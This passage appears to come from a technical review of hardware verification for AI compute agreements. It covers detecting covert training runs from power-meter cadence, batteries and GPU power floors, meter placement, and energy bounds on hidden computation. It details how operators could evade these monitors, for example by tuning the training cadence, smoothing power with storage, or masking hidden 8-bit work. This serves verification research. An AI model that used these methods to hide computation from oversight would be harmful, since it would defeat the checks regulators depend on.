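A window in the top 1% contributes a factor of 5, one in the top quarter contributes 1, and the lowest possible score contributes 0.5. The verifier multiplies the factors as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Without a large run, the factors average 1, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, no matter how long the verifier watches. Two windows that score higher than all 5,000 would be enough to raise an alarm, so an undisguised run could be caught in ten minutes.

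The guarantee depends on the windows being independent when there is no large run, and they would not be if one unusual but permitted job ran for weeks.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs with each version of the uneven-batch disguise:

| Time watched | Caught, version that hides 55% of windows | Caught, version that hides 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | – |
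| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Of the runs that the second version did not detect within the day, 25 had factors that didn't grow on average, so this test would not have caught them however long it continued. Their windows looked too much like those of a facility without a large run.

Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its cadence. With the second version, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows in runs with a cadence between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz. The simulation drew cadences at random from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, so about 80 of the 200 runs should have fallen in that range. If all the runs that escaped were among those 80, roughly a third of the 80 escaped.

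An operator who knew how the detector worked could aim for that range by adjusting the size of the batches or how the GPUs divide the work. The 87% detection rate applies to an operator who chooses the best disguise but does not adjust the cadence. Someone prepared to use 93% more computation to hide training would probably adjust both.

The verifier could also improve the detector. The tracker scores only the best path through the spectra. Adding up the evidence from every possible path raised detection from 45% to 61% of windows for the first version, and from 28% to 36% for the second. Kimpson and colleagues didn't repeat the day-long test with this method, so it isn't clear how many of the 25 runs it would catch.

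### Permitted work with the same rhythm

To see whether more information from the meter could separate training from other periodic work, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers eight features of the power signal or, in one case, the detailed shape of its waveform. All three distinguished simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then labeled five other loads as training at least 97% of the time:

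- a job that performs every part of a training step and then throws away the new weights;
- a job that computes gradients but never updates a model;
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI;
- a power controller that switches up and down;
- inference on requests that arrive in regular bursts.

A better classifier can't distinguish two jobs that draw the same power at every moment, because any meter would give identical readings for both. A faster meter also would not distinguish real training from a job that performs the same optimizer update.

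A company has no obvious reason to run the first job, but some of the others could occur in an honest facility. GPUs also produce a rhythm of their own. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the card's power-management system produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The controllers on different cards should act independently, so this line would grow only with the square root of the number of cards and would be weak compared with the signal from a large synchronized run.

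Researchers who search for gravitational waves list the frequencies where their equipment is known to produce narrow-band noise, and ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make a similar list for each facility, but an operator who knew the list could move the training cadence to one of its frequencies.

The list would also go out of date. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100-megawatt data center in the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. Its power swung by 10–15 megawatts, with a spectral peak at 0.4 Hz. Engineers first noticed the swings after a transmission line went out of service and suspected that the grid had become unstable, but records showed that the data center had been producing them before the outage.

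In about a year of recordings, the line was at 0.7 Hz for the first summer, most often at 0.2 Hz, and eventually at 0.4 Hz. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues don't say what the computers were doing, and they note that a grid company could not practically ask customers about every such pattern. After an alarm, a verifier would likewise have good evidence of a rhythm but no explanation for it, and would need the right to ask for one and check the answer.

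An agreement might also permit fine-tuning or small training runs. These also produce lines, and a line's frequency doesn't reveal the size of the run.

### Simulated cadences and real ones

The simulated training comes from a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built for *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of how data centers affect the grid. They based its cadence of 0.5–1.5 Hz on reports of grid oscillations near 1 Hz that others had linked to AI data centers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents on the electrical behavior of data centers and similar loads, found that almost all simulation studies of these oscillations used simulated or indirect data.

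Real training rhythms may often be slower than the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step, or 0.1–1 Hz. Choukse and colleagues report that large power swings can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the scale of the job. The tracker's search begins at 0.3 Hz, so it would miss the main line of a run with five-second steps, which falls at 0.2 Hz. It might still detect the run from a harmonic, a weaker line at a multiple of the main frequency. The Dominion data center's swings had harmonics because they did not form a smooth wave.

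The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames, since a 16-second frame contains only about three cycles at 0.2 Hz. Longer frames would make it harder to follow a line whose frequency changes quickly, but they would probably still be worth using, especially if the largest runs tend to have the longest steps.

In another respect, the simulation may make the verifier's task harder than it really is. It assumes that power falls by an average of 30% while the GPUs communicate, but in the *EasyRider* example power falls by 80%, and a larger drop would make the line brighter and easier to detect.

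Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half of the simulation themselves, and it has less support. They made it deliberately noisy, as if one large server were using all the power. In a building with thousands of independent servers, much of that noise would cancel out. A large training run would then be easier to find, but so would the faint lines of small permitted jobs, and the threshold of 0.91 might produce too many false alarms.

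A verifier would therefore have to set the threshold from the facility's own records, taken when inspectors were confident that no large run was in progress. Better simulations could help in the meantime. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a way to simulate the power profile of a whole inference facility from measurements of individual servers. The threshold would also need regular checks, because an ordinary software update could change the power pattern of normal inference. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* reports that a common software setting for processing prompts reduces the average speed of power changes by 7–35%, depending on how busy the server is.

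Kimpson and colleagues simulated neither an owner who flattens the load with batteries nor training that abandons synchronized steps. They labeled one test load "asynchronous", but it is an ordinary synchronized run with an unusually unsteady cadence, and the three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of its windows. In real asynchronous training, groups of GPUs update the model without waiting for each other, so they may have no common rhythm. Choukse and colleagues note that such methods can reduce accuracy and slow a model's learning. Nobody has measured how large these losses would be for an operator who chose asynchronous training to avoid detection by a power meter.

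## Allowing for batteries and power smoothing

Data centers have a reason to remove the power swings used in facility-meter monitoring, because the swings cause problems for grids and electrical equipment. Each part of a grid tends to oscillate at certain frequencies, and even small swings in load near one of them can build into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies below about 1 Hz for long transmission lines, at about 1–2.5 Hz for power plants close to each other, and above about 7 Hz for the shafts of large turbines. The training job they recorded had swings at 0.2–3 Hz, which overlap with the first two ranges. The power draw of large training jobs could swing by much more than the roughly 200 megawatts (MW) seen in a January 2019 grid oscillation. An unstable generating unit in Florida drove that oscillation, which stopped only when operators took the unit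 out of service.

Synchronized workloads also cause failures closer to the chips, in transformers and backup power supplies, according to NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals*, part of the tuning guide for its GB200 racks.

*NERC's level 3 alert puts data centres on notice* (Bonner, 2026) reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an urgent warning about AI data centers' power fluctuations. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026, NERC and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, each sent the federal energy regulator a proposal on computing loads.

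An operator may also get power sooner by installing batteries. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* calls them "essential infrastructure" and says many utilities offer faster connections to sites that can adjust their load. A verifier therefore can't treat smoothing equipment as a sign of concealment, and an agreement that banned it would conflict with what grid companies want.

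### Extra work during the pauses

The simplest way to smooth the load is filler computation, pointless arithmetic that the GPUs do while they wait for the gradient exchange. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity about once a millisecond, starts matrix multiplications when activity falls, and backs off when training resumes. It slowed training by less than 5%, but the constant checking occupied many CPU cores, and a fault in the filler program could crash the training job. Filler also wastes electricity, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* puts its cost at tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt site.

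NVIDIA has built a similar function into the GPU itself, starting with the GB200. The owner sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra power whenever its real work would use less. NVIDIA's current documentation lists settings for the minimum, how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip waits before ramping down. Changing them requires administrator access, which an owner always has.

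In a simulation based on the recorded training job, Choukse and colleagues found that a power floor at 90% of the GPU's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. That is the highest floor the GB200 allows, and the chip can briefly exceed its rated power by 10%, so its power can still vary by a fifth of the rating. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the floor alone would not keep the job within that limit.

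The GB200 has a lifetime counter for power smoothing because the function wears out with use. A verifier might be able to use the counter to check how much smoothing a GPU had done, if the reading could be trusted.

### Storing energy between phases

A battery or capacitor bank can charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while they compute. This avoids most of the wasted electricity without changing or slowing training. Choukse and colleagues rate storage as the most reliable and energy-efficient of the three methods, but also the most expensive.

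The batteries that most data centers already have are probably unsuitable for smoothing power. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains that backup batteries typically supply power for a few minutes and aren't meant for repeated smoothing. Some companies have bought dedicated systems instead. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus data center in Memphis.

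*EasyRider* describes a smaller unit that sits between a rack and the rest of the building. The Stanford team built a 10-kilowatt prototype with a lithium battery and an electrical filter. It turned sudden 80% drops in power into gradual changes lasting tens of seconds. In a comparison on an old two-GPU server, it used 19% less energy than filler computation.

### The price of flattening a 100 MW load

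Suppose a cluster draws 100 MW while computing, and its power drops by 30% for 35% of each one-second cycle. Its average power is

0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW

To hold the site at that average, an energy store has to absorb 19.5 MW for 0.35 seconds and then supply 10.5 MW for 0.65 seconds. Both come to about 6.8 megajoules, or 1.9 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which is very little for a site this size. But the cycle repeats 86,400 times a day, so about 164 megawatt-hours (MWh) flows in each day and about the same amount flows out. The cost therefore comes mainly from handling 19.5 MW and from wear, not from storing 1.9 kWh.

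The *EasyRider* prototype cost about $3,500 in parts, or 35 cents per watt of rack power. At that rate, covering the whole 100 MW would cost $35 million, excluding installation. The parts needed to smooth a 30% drop would probably cost less, since the prototype handles much deeper drops.

*Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every MWh entering or leaving a battery causes $20 of wear. It assumes $5 for a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but tolerates rapid cycling better. In the example, wear would come to about $2.4 million a year for a battery or $0.6 million for supercapacitors. The paper also assumes that a battery loses 3% of the energy on the way in and another 3% on the way out, which would waste about 10 MWh a day in the example.

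The table compares the three methods for this load, assuming that the whole load is GPUs running at their rated power and that electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, as in *EasyRider*.

| Method | Training speed lost | Average extra power | Cost of extra energy per year | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation that closes the whole gap | under 5% | 10.5 MW | $9.2 million | none |
| GPU power floor at 90% | little | 7 MW | $6.1 million | built into the GPU |
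| Battery | none | 0.4 MW | $0.4 million | $35 million, plus $2.4 million a year in wear |

Battery life is the least certain part of the estimate. *EasyRider*'s aging model predicts a life of about 60 years on one recorded power trace and about ten on a harsher one, because each cycle uses less than 1% of the battery's capacity. However, the largest dips in one of the paper's test traces came about 22 seconds apart, while the example has one every second. A battery just large enough to handle 19.5 MW at the prototype's maximum rate would hold about 8 MWh. It would cycle the equivalent of about 20 full charges a day, much heavier use than in either trace. The owner would need roughly 50 MWh to bring average use relative to capacity down to that of the ten-year case.

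Even so, storage is cheap compared with the disguises. *EasyRider* puts the price of its unit at less than 1.25% of that of a GB200 rack, which implies that the racks for a 100 MW load cost about $2.8 billion. Varying the amount of work in each step, the only disguise that hid most five-minute windows from the cadence tracker, needed at least 81% more computation in small-scale tests. If that held for a large model, an operator who wanted to finish on time would have to buy another $2.3 billion of hardware. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding from a power meter is expensive, but they did not model storage, so their conclusion holds only if the verifier can rule out a large energy store between the meter and the GPUs.

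### The rhythm that remains after smoothing

Equipment designed to satisfy a grid company doesn't necessarily remove the whole rhythm. With the GPU's 90% floor, the load in the example would still dip from 100 to 90 MW, a third of the original swing. In simulations, halving the swing near the training frequency barely affected the tracker. The tracker might well still work on a load smoothed this way, but nobody has tried it.

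Storage removes much more of the power swing. The *EasyRider* prototype limits changes to 10% of rated power per second, and its battery control reduces a 1 Hz swing by a factor of about 63, which would shrink the 30 MW swing in the example to about half a megawatt. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a 40 MW battery with a 20 MW supercapacitor, which together reduced a 20 MW oscillation at 0.5 Hz to less than 1 MW.

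Half a megawatt on a 90 MW load may still be detectable. The tracker compares each frequency with the others in its search band, and this kind of store weakens all of them, so the training line could still stand out if the meter were precise enough. Pumps, fans and other equipment that bypass the store would add noise. An operator trying to hide training could also smooth the load more than the utility required, though a verifier might reasonably ask why. Kimpson and colleagues accept that the meter would detect no signal if the store were large enough to flatten the load completely.

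### Where to put the meter

Kimpson and colleagues suggest two responses. The verifier can place the meter between the energy store and the GPUs, where the swings in power draw have not been smoothed. It can also meter the store itself, because the store can smooth out a one-second cycle in power draw only by charging and discharging on the same cycle.

The readings are related by

GPU power = power from the grid + power from the store

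where the last term is negative while the store charges. In the example, the grid meter would give a steady 89.5 MW while the store alternated between −19.5 and +10.5 MW. Adding the two recovers the original 70 and 100 MW, as long as the clocks on the two meters agree to within a small fraction of a second.

A meter on the energy store has to be as fast as one on the building and cover every part of the store. In the system that Mohammadi and colleagues simulated, the supercapacitor handles most of the fast cycle and the battery handles slower changes, so a meter on the battery alone could miss most of the fast cycle. NVIDIA's guidance for site batteries calls for real-time readings of current and power, so many sites will already have suitable instruments. But the owner runs them, so the verifier would need its own sealed meter or a way to check the owner's.

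Filler computation and the GPU's power floor smooth the load inside the chip, before it reaches the first cable, so moving the meter doesn't help. The verifier would have to look for the remaining swing in power or use other evidence, such as total energy, which smoothing does not hide. A fast probe on the GPU's supply cable might distinguish filler from training by its frequencies, but the power floor might fill in the brief dip that reveals an optimizer update. The published probe studies used an older card, the H200, and did not test either kind of smoothing.

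### Stores inside the racks

Choukse and colleagues and *EasyRider* both favor putting energy storage in or beside each rack, partly because storage there also protects the building's internal wiring. This is the least convenient place for a verifier, because every meter outside the rack then measures a smoothed load.

Such racks are already on sale. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies in which capacitors take up about half the volume and hold 65 joules per GPU. When tested during language model training, these power supplies cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30%. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin racks store about six times as much energy as the previous generation, or roughly 390 joules per GPU.

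The 100 MW cluster would have about 760 racks and 55,000 GPUs, so flattening its one-second cycle takes about 125 joules per GPU. The GB300's capacitors hold about half the energy needed. Vera Rubin's hold three times what is needed, although its GPUs may also draw more power. An operator with the newest racks might therefore be able to flatten a one-second cycle without buying extra equipment or intending to hide anything.

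Slower power cycles are harder to smooth because the energy needed grows with the length of the cycle. Smoothing the same pattern over a 20-second cycle would take about 2,500 joules per GPU, far more than these capacitors hold. A large run with long steps would still need batteries to hide its power cycle from a facility meter, but the tracker would have to search lower frequencies to find it.

In the GB300, the power swings remain on the direct-current side of the power supplies, which feeds the computing trays. A verifier could measure power there, but would need a meter for each of the 760 racks instead of one for the building. Sampling could reduce the number of meters, because every rack in a synchronized run has the same rhythm. If a hidden run used a tenth of the racks, meters on 22 randomly chosen racks would have a 90% chance of covering at least one rack in that run. As with spot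 checks on servers, the owner must not know which racks have a working meter.

Inspectors would also have to check for additional energy storage between the rack meter and the chips. Storing 125 joules per GPU in capacitors like those in the GB300 would take up about as much space as all the rack's power supplies, so the capacitors should be hard to miss when a server is open. Supercapacitors or small batteries would take up less space, so inspectors would need to know what the inside of an unmodified server looks like.

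## Bounding the computation that an energy total can hide

Batteries and capacitors can flatten a cluster's power draw, but they barely change how much energy it uses in a day. A verifier could therefore check only the daily energy total and ignore the pattern of the readings.

Kimpson and colleagues look for the repeating pattern of training to detect whether a large run is in progress. An energy total doesn't show that pattern, but it might show how much computation took place, and the legal thresholds are amounts of computation. If a site used far more energy than its declared work could need, the operator would have to explain the excess.

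In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive a hidden-compute bound, β, which is the most undeclared work that an energy total can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Their measurements on NVIDIA A100s give a β of 1.16, so an energy total alone rules out very little.

### The three-times argument

There is good reason to expect a better result. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training on a token must take about three times the energy of inference, because it takes about three times the computation. They speculate that energy will become more important to classifiers as operators learn to defeat the other features.

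The argument holds for one model processing a fixed number of tokens in a fixed way. To use it as a test, a verifier has to know how much energy the declared inference should have taken, which can vary by much more than a factor of three. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an H100 running Qwen3-8B, a small language model, used 4.70 joules per generated token when it served one request at a time and 0.10 joules when it served 64 together. For a model four times as large, the energy per token fell from 12.85 joules to 0.30.

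Suppose an operator declares that it served requests one at a time but really served them in groups of 64. Each token then leaves 4.6 joules unaccounted for. If training on a token takes three times 0.10 joules, the operator could train on about 15 tokens for every token served. The verifier could ask for records of how the operator grouped its requests, but even with an exact count of the declared operations, it could not determine from that count how much energy they should have used.

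### What one operation costs

A GPU's power draw is roughly

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power the machine would draw without computing anything. An operation takes energy because transistors switch. The amount depends on how many of them switch and on the square of the supply voltage, and the operator influences both.

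To measure how far r can vary, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices of the same size on one A100 in 60 ways. They combined five number formats, six data patterns and two memory layouts.

| What the operator chooses | From cheapest to most expensive | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5 times |
| Data values | all zeros to patterns that flip every bit | 1.88 times |
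| Location of the data | on the chip to the GPU's main memory | 1.04 times |
| Clock speed | low voltage to high voltage | about 1.5 times (an estimate) |

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers with every bit flipping. Where the data was stored made little difference because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches. It would probably matter more for work limited by memory speed, such as generating text one token at a time.

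Kimpson and colleagues estimated the clock figure rather than measuring it, because their computing center didn't let users set the clock. They assumed that voltage can move about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. Clock speed affects the energy per operation only through voltage, so at a fixed voltage, a slower clock makes the work take longer without reducing the energy per operation.

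Other measurements also show that data values can have a large effect on power. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024) reports that changing only the data changed power by almost 40%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an A100 drew 67% more power with matrices of random numbers than with matrices of the same size filled with a fixed value.

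The format's effect on energy use is harder to predict than the table suggests. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that emulating 32-bit matrix multiplication with 16-bit arithmetic on a GB200 was about 40% more energy-efficient than doing it directly. But *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that inference in an 8-bit format could use up to 56% more energy than in a 16-bit one when the GPU handled few requests at once, because converting the numbers takes extra work. With more requests, the 8-bit format generally used less energy.

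### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Let C_dec be the number of operations the operator declares and C_cov the number it hides. The total energy over the period is

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E₀

where r_dec and r_cov are the average energy per declared and hidden operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E from a meter it trusts and C_dec from the declaration. The derivation takes for granted that the declared work really ran, which the verifier has to establish in some other way.

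Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only when the total is too high for honest work. An honest operator might have had expensive data and high overhead, and the verifier has to allow for both. There is no alarm as long as

E ≤ r_hi × C_dec + E₀,hi

The worst case for the verifier is an operator whose declared work actually cost the least possible amount, r_lo, with the lowest possible overhead. The difference between what the verifier allows and what the work really used is then available for hidden operations. Dividing it by the energy of the cheapest hidden operation gives the energy limit:

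C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_cov

where ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead. Now divide everything by C_max, the number of operations the machine could do in the whole period in its declared number format, and write h for the share of that capacity the declared work takes up. The energy limit becomes

β ≤ sh + b, with s = (r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov and b = ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max)

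Each declared operation brings some uncertainty about its cost, so more declared work provides more cover.

Hidden work also needs time on the GPU. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If hidden operations run γ times as fast as declared ones, the capacity limit is

β ≤ γ(1 − h)

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. The energy limit rises as the operator declares more work and the capacity limit falls, so β is largest where they meet. Setting sh + b equal to γ(1 − h) gives

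h = (γ − b)/(s + γ) and β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

### The main case

In the main case, the operator declares 16-bit work and hides 8-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm the declared format. That assumption narrows r_dec to 1.10–2.19 picojoules, and its value within that range depends mostly on the data. Without the check, the range would be about 17 times as wide.

To measure the energy of a hidden operation, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added increasing amounts of 8-bit multiplication, and left the GPU idle for the rest of the window. Each added operation raised the total energy by 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence limit, 0.51. Both figures are below the 0.786 picojoules in the earlier experiment because the GPU draws its baseline power whether or not the hidden work runs, so a hidden operation adds only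 the energy of its own switching.

The overhead came from 25 readings of an idle GPU. A cold card drew 62.9 watts, while one that had just finished heavy work briefly drew 96.2. With a 5% allowance for meter error at each end, the gap is 41.2 watts. NVIDIA's published peak speeds for the A100 are 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit, so γ = 2. The other two values are

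s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.26

(The trillions of operations cancel the trillionths of a joule.) The bound is then

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16

and it occurs when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. At that level, the GPU does 131 trillion declared operations a second. Uncertainty about their cost amounts to 143 watts, and uncertainty about the overhead adds 41. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 watts will pay for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second. The GPU is free for 58% of the time, and 58% of 624 trillion is also about 361 trillion.

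β can exceed one because it is measured against the GPU's capacity in 16-bit operations, 312 trillion a second, while the hidden work uses a format in which the GPU is twice as fast. At that speed, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity takes a little over half the time.

| Share of capacity declared (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
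| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The energy total is useful only in the upper rows, where the operator declares little work. When the declared work is above 42%, the operator could fill all of the GPU's free time with hidden work without exceeding the energy limit, so the verifier learns nothing from the meter that it couldn't calculate from the declaration.

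The result for hidden 16-bit work may be more relevant to rules on training, because Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch and expect a hidden run to use 16-bit arithmetic. Hidden 16-bit work uses at least 0.76 picojoules per operation and runs no faster than declared work, so β falls to 0.66, with 34% of capacity declared and the remaining 66% left for the hidden run. If the declared work were worthless to the operator, the operator would lose 34% of throughput, which is within the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for disguises against a cable probe.

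In the worst case, the declared work might well have to be close to worthless, because the low-energy end of the range comes from multiplying zeros. In a separate test of data values, processing ordinary random numbers took nearly as much energy as processing the patterns that flip every bit. An operator doing real work for customers would therefore probably be near the high-energy end already, with much less spare energy for hidden computation. If an operator did declare worthless work, a verifier who could inspect the data might notice that it was mostly zeros.

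### Hidden work that passed the check

The bound is a calculation, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested whether a real GPU could hide work this way. They ran pairs of ten-second windows on another A100. In the honest window, the GPU performed a given number of 16-bit operations on data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle. In the other, it performed the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The hidden work counted as undetected if the window's total energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

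| Share of capacity declared | Hidden work that passed, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

In the first pair, the honest window averaged 1,291 joules and the other 1,279, a difference of less than 1%. In the last result, the repeat that used the most energy was within 1% of the alarm threshold.

These runs show that at least 0.41 of a machine's capacity can escape the check. The true maximum should be between that and the calculated 1.16, because the calculation assumes the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for hidden work, all on the same GPU in the same ten seconds. Nobody has shown that one run can achieve all of these. In the tests, the energy-intensive honest work took 1.84 picojoules per operation, compared with 2.19 in the calculation, and the hidden work took 0.54, compared with 0.51.

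The test programs also ran well below the GPU's published peak speeds. With more than about 24% of capacity declared, the declared and hidden work no longer fit into ten seconds, so the tests could not reach the 42% at which the calculated bound is highest. For declared work of up to 24%, the formula gives a bound of about 0.77. An operator with faster programs could exceed it, so Kimpson and colleagues don't present it as the real limit.

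The upper figure also has a weakness, because the GPU's clock stayed within 3% of one speed during the measurements of declared work, and a real operator can change it. If the clock widened the range of r_dec by the estimated factor of 1.5, the formula would give a β of roughly 1.3 to 1.45. Slower clocks might also let hidden operations use less energy. So 1.16 is a cautious bound for a GPU at the tested clock speeds, but possibly not for an operator who can choose other speeds.

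### Adding other checks

An energy total is more useful to a verifier who also has other information. Kimpson and colleagues calculate β for a cumulative series of checks and assumptions. The last column below converts their figures into the number of A100s it would take to hide the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in a year.

| Added check or assumption | What it changes | β | A100s needed to hide 10^25 operations in a year |
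|---|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | Cost of declared work is 1.10–2.19 picojoules | 1.16 | 900 |
| Declared work re-executed, with the clock visible | Uncertainty in that cost falls to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 | 3,000 |
| Hidden work resembles a measured language model | Cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 | 14,000 |
| GPU in use throughout | Uncertainty in overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | 17,000 |

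The conversion applies the single-GPU bound to every GPU and is only a rough guide. Kimpson and colleagues don't give a bound for a whole facility, because an operator can choose how to divide declared work among its GPUs. A facility meter also measures the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make the overhead less certain.

In **re-execution**, the verifier runs the declared work again on its own hardware with the same data, so it no longer has to allow for data that takes more energy to process than the data the operator really used. It still has to allow for differences between its hardware and the operator's. Across four A100s of the same model, measured energy use agreed to within 2–3%. Kimpson and colleagues assume a slightly larger gap of 0.05 picojoules, which gives a β of 0.34. If the verifier had chips from another manufacturer and the gap were 0.2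 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

This step works only if the verifier can also find out the clock speed of the operator's GPUs. Suppose the declared work takes 2.19 picojoules per operation on the verifier's hardware. The operator might have used about 1.46 by running at a lower voltage. Putting that range into the formula gives a β of 0.99, hardly better than confirming the format alone.

A verifier could learn the clock speed in three ways. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the site could lock its clocks under the agreement, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock from the GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these is deployable today. A future system might therefore achieve the figures of 0.34 and below, but a verifier with today's equipment is limited to about 1.

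**The type of hidden work.** The step to 0.071 assumes, without checking, that the operator's hidden work is useful. In the main case, the hidden operation that uses the least energy multiplies zeros, which is useless. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Two versions used at least 2.53 and 3.16 picojoules per operation, and the table uses the lower figure.

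Useful work could well take less energy than that. Even the most energy-intensive 16-bit multiplication in the main experiment took only 2.19 picojoules, so the language-model layer was probably not a very efficient program. Multiplying the 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit zeros by 1.88, the factor for data values, suggests that 8-bit work on realistic data could take about 1.5 picojoules, which would make β 0.12 instead of 0.071. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that their figure is not a minimum for all useful computation.

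A verifier might prefer to assume only that the hidden work is in a 16-bit format. This assumption doesn't combine with the language-model assumption, but it lowers β from 0.34 to 0.23 after re-execution.

**The state of the GPU.** The last step excludes the overhead of a cold, unused card, because the GPU is busy throughout in the worst case. This leaves β at 0.059, and uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70% of that. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.03.

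Power smoothing on newer chips could make the overhead much less certain. An honest operator might switch on the GB200's power floor, so the verifier would have to allow for the energy it burns. An operator who secretly turned the floor off could use that energy for hidden work. None of the A100 measurements cover this possibility.

### Estimates when the operator cooperates

Energy is a much better guide to computation when nobody is trying to mislead the verifier. In 2026, a researcher posted results online from two small experiments in estimating the number of operations in a training run from GPU readings. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a hobbyist computer with an NVIDIA GPU, and 21 kinds of training run. The researcher repeatedly split these at random into 14 for calibration and seven for testing. The estimates for the test runs were off by an average of 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits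 at least one was off by more than 10%.

The second experiment used two V100s, an older data-center GPU, and 88 kinds of run. The median error was 15.1% with power, memory activity and the traffic between the GPUs as inputs, and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used all the readings reduced the error to 10.4%.

These errors are far smaller than a β of 1.16 would suggest because the experiments held constant most of what β allows to vary. Each experiment used a single number format, kept the GPUs at least 80% busy, and calibrated the estimate on the machine being tested. The programs were all training runs on random text, so the energy per operation hardly changed between them.

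The researcher then tried to distort the V100 estimates without more than doubling the GPU time. The most effective change raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low, enough to make a run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations look like one of 10^26. Unusually large batches and unusual model designs caused the biggest errors, while limiting the GPUs' power had almost no effect. The neural network's estimates were the most accurate on ordinary runs but also the easiest to distort. The researcher didn't check whether a model would still learn well with these changes, so the full penalty for using them is unknown.

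If the verifier can trust the GPU's own counters, it doesn't need to infer computation from energy at all. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a method that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters. One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working, and another gives the clock speed. Then

share of peak speed = share of cycles active × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

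In controlled tests, this estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure for nearly all matrix multiplications, after correcting for the padding that GPUs add to matrices of awkward sizes. On 608 real training jobs, it differed from the software's own count by an average of 6.2 points. These jobs ran at about 25% of peak speed, so the typical disagreement was about a quarter of the total. On one very large job, the two figures were within a point of each other on average over 711 hours on 6,144 GPUs.

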